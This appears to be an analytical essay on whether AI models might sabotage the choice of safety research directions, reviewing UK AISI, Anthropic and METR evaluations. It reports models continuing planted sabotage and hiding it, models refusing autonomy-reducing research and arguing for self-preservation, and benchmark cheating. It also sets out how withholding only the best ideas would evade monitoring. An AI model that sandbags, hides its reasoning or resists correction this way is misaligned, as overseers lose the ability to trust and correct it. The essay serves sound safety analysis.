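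A program can still combine the methods to protect what it could have achieved without the model. It could supervise important projects closely, reserve part of its budget and include people's own rankings among its advisers. In the illustration, even perfect protection would secure 50 of the 180 units possible with an honest model. The other 130 depend on the model sharing its best ideas and doing its best work. As models become more capable, the honest-model baseline rises while the no-model baseline stays roughly the same, so these bounds will cover a shrinking share of what a program could lose.

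## How serious the threat is

The case for taking sabotage of research direction seriously rests on four premises:

1. Research programs will rely on models to choose directions.
2. A model might be inclined to sabotage that choice.
3. It could do so often enough to matter without anyone noticing.
4. The loss would be large and hard to recover.

Each of the four premises assumes the ones before it, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole case about 41%, and someone who gives each 50% should give the whole case about 6%. People who disagree widely about the threat may therefore disagree only mildly about each premise.

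### Whether programs will rely on models for direction

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still make the final decisions on priorities, which is a good reason to doubt the first premise. But people choosing from a shortlist can't pick an option that was left off it, and models do much of the work of preparing shortlists.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a similar threat to governments, called "decision sabotage", in which a model influences what a government does by shaping the information and ideas that reach important officials. Anthropic thought that governments accounted for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers themselves. A research director who reads a model's literature survey and ranked proposals is in much the same position as those officials. Yet when Anthropic discusses its own research, it concentrates on how well the model does the work and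 says much less about how the model might influence the choice of work.

Reliance on AI will probably grow as Anthropic develops its automated agents for safety research. Still, the first premise is a forecast, and research programs can control whether it comes true. A team can write its own shortlist before it reads the model's, which would take perhaps an afternoon. Teams may stop doing this if their ideas rarely beat the model's, and in the project by Chen and colleagues, starting from human ideas did not improve the results.

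### Whether a model would be inclined to sabotage research

The most direct public evidence on the second premise comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and most of it is reassuring.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four Claude models: pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In each test, a model played a research agent inside a leading AI company and had to complete a whole task without human help. The 297 scenarios varied in research purpose, method, and whether the research threatened the model's continued operation. Language models graded the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed the results.

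UK AISI found no case in which a model started sabotaging research unprompted. The graders flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers attributed the flags to grading errors. If each of the 297 scenarios gave a model one independent opportunity for sabotage, finding no cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. That rate would be low for buggy code, but it is less reassuring if a model saves its sabotage for the few choices that matter most.

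In a second set of tests, UK AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. A separate model wrote realistic histories of an agent sabotaging a safety task. UK AISI cut these off at various points and gave them to the tested model as the history of the task so far. The tested model could then correct the sabotage or continue it. UK AISI also compared each model's private reasoning with what it told the user.

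| Model | How often it actively continued the sabotage | How often its output then hid what its reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers only cases in which the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview disguised its actions so much more often.

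These figures measure how often models continue sabotage that has already begun, so they don't show that 7% of Mythos Preview's ordinary work contains sabotage. The model may have been continuing a pattern in the text, and UK AISI considers it unclear whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it. But agents do take over work from other agents, and one that builds on a slanted literature survey could keep a research program on a bad course that another agent set.

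The main limitation is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, studied this problem in earlier tests on GPT-5 and three older Claude models. They built their simulation to resemble the coding tool that Anthropic's staff use. On ordinary tasks, the best model could pick the simulated transcript out of a pair only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, largely because the stakes were unusually high. However, a model that suspects a test whenever the stakes are high might also suspect one in real high-stakes work, which may make this less of a problem. Souly and colleagues also caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't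 be caught.

The earlier round found no sabotage either, but two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often openly refused to help. They objected, for example, to research that would reduce models' autonomy, and sometimes argued that self-preservation was worth keeping in certain circumstances. So some models have expressed preferences about which safety research should happen.

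In the later tests, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. Training may have changed the models' preferences, or only whether the models express them. METR initially wanted more analysis of a similar fall in refusals by Opus 4.6. It dropped the point after Anthropic explained the cause, but that explanation isn't public.

Neither published account describes a scenario in which the model chooses a research direction. In the suite that Souly and colleagues describe, the model is given a research goal, which is always to improve, change or monitor an AI model's behaviour. The activities they name are generating training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitors to flag suspicious activity. A model could write a slanted summary or choose a weak monitor, which comes close to steering the research, but it doesn't decide what to study. UK AISI likewise describes the newer scenarios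 as tasks for the model to carry out.

Even if a scenario tested the choice of direction, it would be difficult to grade. Most of the graders' false alarms in the earlier round were cases where a model did something suboptimal and gave a reasonable justification. Souly and colleagues thought these models had probably misunderstood the scenario, but couldn't rule out sabotage. An agent that was deliberately steering research would leave the same kind of transcript, in which it made a worse choice and justified it reasonably.

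The evidence makes frequent, crude sabotage by these models unlikely, but it is much less informative about whether a model would give its best advice in a planning meeting.

### Whether anyone would notice

Anthropic's main answer to the third premise is that diffuse sandbagging is more likely to be detected the more damage it does. In its April 2026 update, Anthropic called damage and the chance of detection "closely correlated", because serious harm would take many pieces of poor work and researchers would notice the drop in quality.

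This reasoning is sound when a model makes all its work a little worse, but it can fail when the model withholds only its best ideas. Suppose the values of a model's ideas follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, and a program would otherwise pursue all of them. One saboteur makes every idea 22% less valuable. Another withholds the best 1% and leaves the rest alone. Both reduce the total value by about 22%, but they look very different to someone reading the ideas:

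| | Loss of total value | Fall in the value of the median idea |
|---|---|---|
| Makes every idea worse | 22% | 22% |
| Withholds the best 1% | 22% | Less than 1% |

An attentive researcher might notice the first saboteur. The second would be harder to notice because its typical idea is almost as good as before. Its average idea is worse, but that average depends heavily on a few rare successes, so researchers would need a long record to measure it and an honest model's average to compare it with.

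Anthropic's claim only indirectly covers ideas the model doesn't state. Researchers may become suspicious if the ideas they receive seem poor for such a capable model, but not if those ideas look normal.

Anthropic could reply that the second saboteur needs more skill, because it has to recognise its best ideas before anyone has tested them and then conceal them consistently. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview could avoid detection so reliably, even on simple tasks. This argument is reasonable for that model, but it will weaken as models get better at judging research.

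Anthropic expects monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. It wrote this in both February and April, when discussing targeted sabotage. This doesn't contradict the argument about diffuse sandbagging, which concerns a different pathway. But that argument depends on informal observation by the people who use the model, which Anthropic also lists as a kind of monitoring for targeted sabotage. If this observation works less well for hypotheses, researchers are less likely to notice a poor set of hypotheses, whether the sabotage is targeted or diffuse.

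Anthropic also argues that a complicated plan would have to spread among many copies of a model through messages and files, where a person or an automated monitor would probably find it. This does make an elaborate attack harder, but copies that share a reason to withhold certain ideas can each act on it without a plan.

Reading the model's reasoning may help more than reading its output. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage in the UK tests, it often revealed in its reasoning what it hid in its output. A monitor could look for promising ideas that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. But in February, Anthropic judged that most of the remaining risk was in cases where sandbagging takes little thought because the motive and method are obvious from the context. Not trying very hard to find an idea is probably one of those cases.

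### How Anthropic and METR rate the safeguards

For each pathway, Anthropic lists the factors that make serious harm unlikely and rates each one as strong, moderate or weak. The ratings for diffuse sandbagging changed between February and April:

| Mitigating factor | February 2026, Opus 4.6 | April 2026, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The model probably lacks the inclination | Strong | Moderate |
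| People limit how far they depend on the model or trust it | Weak | Moderate |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak |
| Training rewards good performance on similar tasks | Weak | Weak |

In February, the case rested mainly on the model's lack of inclination to misbehave. By April, Anthropic was less sure of this, partly because Mythos Preview was more capable and better at some of the skills needed to hide misbehaviour.

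The second factor improved, but it also came to mean checks on finished work instead of frequent human participation in the research. Those checks do little to protect the choice of what to work on. For sabotage of direction, the April case depends mostly on one moderate factor, the model's probable lack of inclination to attempt it.

Anthropic's August report organises its argument by kind of misalignment, so its ratings don't correspond exactly to the earlier ones. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that a model had severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected its behaviour in many situations. It was less confident that safeguards would prevent harm from such a model, and rated the share of harm they would fail to prevent as "somewhat low". Its main argument that repeated misbehaviour would lead to detection explicitly excludes diffuse sandbagging, which the report treats separately.

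In September, Anthropic kept its overall rating of catastrophic alignment risk at "low" for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. As in August, it cited recent incidents, so readers can infer little from the rating about how Anthropic's view of research sabotage has changed.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR "mostly" agreed with the February case that diffuse sandbagging by Opus 4.6 contributed little to the expected risk of catastrophe, but found a significant issue with the reasoning. The case relied on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal misaligned behaviour, which METR thought wasn't sensitive enough to give strong assurance that the model lacked the inclination to sandbag. METR fully agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about targeted sabotage and found no significant problem with the reasoning behind it.

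METR had several reasons for doubting the assessment. It expected models to recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour, none of it severe, that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's broader claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

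METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is good evidence against dramatic misbehaviour but almost no evidence against sabotage of research direction, because neglecting a research question doesn't cause an incident.

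METR's review isn't fully independent, since Anthropic could veto its publication. The final text contains plenty of criticism, though, and METR reports that Anthropic made only one redaction, which led METR to reword one minor point. But METR was reviewing the case for Opus 4.6, in which the model's lack of inclination to sabotage was still a strong factor. METR's doubts about that factor would matter at least as much for a more capable model with no better safeguards.

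### How much sabotage adds to honest error

The obvious objection to the fourth premise is that research programs can recover, because a later model may state the idea that an earlier one withheld, or people may find it themselves. Anthropic argues that most of the harm from targeted sabotage could be reversed if people caught it reasonably quickly. This is plausible for a tampered experiment, which a team can rerun, but less so for a neglected research question, because the team must first notice the neglect. By then, a company may already have deployed the system that the research should have made safer.

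Whether a loss is large also depends on the standard used. Anthropic is mainly concerned with actions that would greatly increase the chance of major harm, and its example is a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A research program could lose half its value to a bad agenda without coming near that standard if other programs covered the same questions.

Researchers also disagree about how much sabotage adds to the harm that honest models could do. Some stress scheming, in which a model behaves well to keep its developers' trust while pursuing aims they would reject. Bowkis and colleagues, writing in May 2026, argue that undetected honest errors are enough to make automated safety research fail, even without sabotage. On this view, a research program could rely on models that are trying their best and still become confident that an unsafe system is safe.

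A calculation shows how both sides could be right at different times. Suppose a safety plan depends on ten independent judgements by a model, and a serious error in any of them would ruin it. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model is a saboteur, in which case the plan fails.

| Chance of an undetected honest error in each judgement | Chance of failure from honest error alone | Chance of failure with possible sabotage included |
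|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 43% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% |

When honest errors are common, sabotage adds little to the total risk, and a program would do better to concentrate on the errors. Once honest errors are rare, sabotage accounts for about half the remaining risk. The calculation assumes that a saboteur always succeeds, which overstates the risk from sabotage. It also treats the chance of sabotage as fixed, which could understate the risk, since more capable models may make fewer mistakes and also be better at hiding a bad aim.

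In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. People can evaluate empirical work relatively well, because they can inspect the results and other researchers can repeat the experiments. Conceptual work, such as arguing about how a far more capable system would behave, is harder to evaluate because there may be no experiment to settle the question and experts disagree about what good work looks like.

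Carlsmith treats poor evaluation as a problem even when a model isn't scheming. Scheming makes the problem worse because a schemer, unlike an honest model, can choose its errors to get past the people checking them. It can put its worst work where the checks are weakest, and deliberately hold back on safety research while doing well elsewhere. Choosing a research agenda is more like conceptual work than empirical work, since it depends on arguments about research that nobody has done. It is therefore one of the areas where a schemer would have the most room for sabotage.

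For models in use in 2026, poor but honest judgement probably harms safety research more than deliberate sabotage does. The evaluations found no spontaneous sabotage, while plenty of evidence shows that both models and people judge research proposals poorly. The risk of sabotage is still not negligible. In the earlier illustration, a program with a sabotaging model lost 96 of the 180 units it could have achieved in a year. If there is a 5% chance that the model is sabotaging, the expected loss is 4.8 units, or a little under 3% of the total. That would justify some spending on checks, but not a large reserve whose cost exceeded the expected loss.

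### What would change each side's mind

Anthropic's argument about detection is the easiest to test, because testing it doesn't require a naturally misaligned model. With the research teams' advance consent, a company could secretly instruct a model to withhold its best ideas from some teams and do its best for others, then ask each team which version it had. With 40 teams, 27 or more correct answers would be hard to attribute to chance and would support the claim that researchers notice when a model holds back. If the teams did no better than guessing and the withheld ideas proved valuable, Anthropic would have good reason to stop applying the claim to ideas.

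People who think the threat is small should reconsider whether models are inclined to sabotage research if a model repeatedly gives worse advice when the research could lead to its own replacement than when the same research concerns an unrelated model. Souly and colleagues already vary this condition in their scenarios, so evaluators could extend the comparison to planning. Stronger evidence would be reasoning in which a model identified a better research direction and decided not to mention it.

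Those who stress scheming should worry less if models gave equally good advice in both conditions and couldn't tell the tests from real planning sessions. They should also worry less if researchers reliably caught models instructed to withhold ideas, or if models couldn't tell their best ideas from their ordinary ones. A null result should count for little if the model recognised the test. But someone who treats every null result as a sign that the model is hiding its aims leaves no way for evidence to count against the threat.

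Bowkis and colleagues would have less reason to focus on honest errors if those errors became rare or easy to detect while doubts about models' aims remained. They would have more reason if honest models kept leading research programs into the same dead ends as suspect models, because removing the saboteurs would then do little to improve the research.
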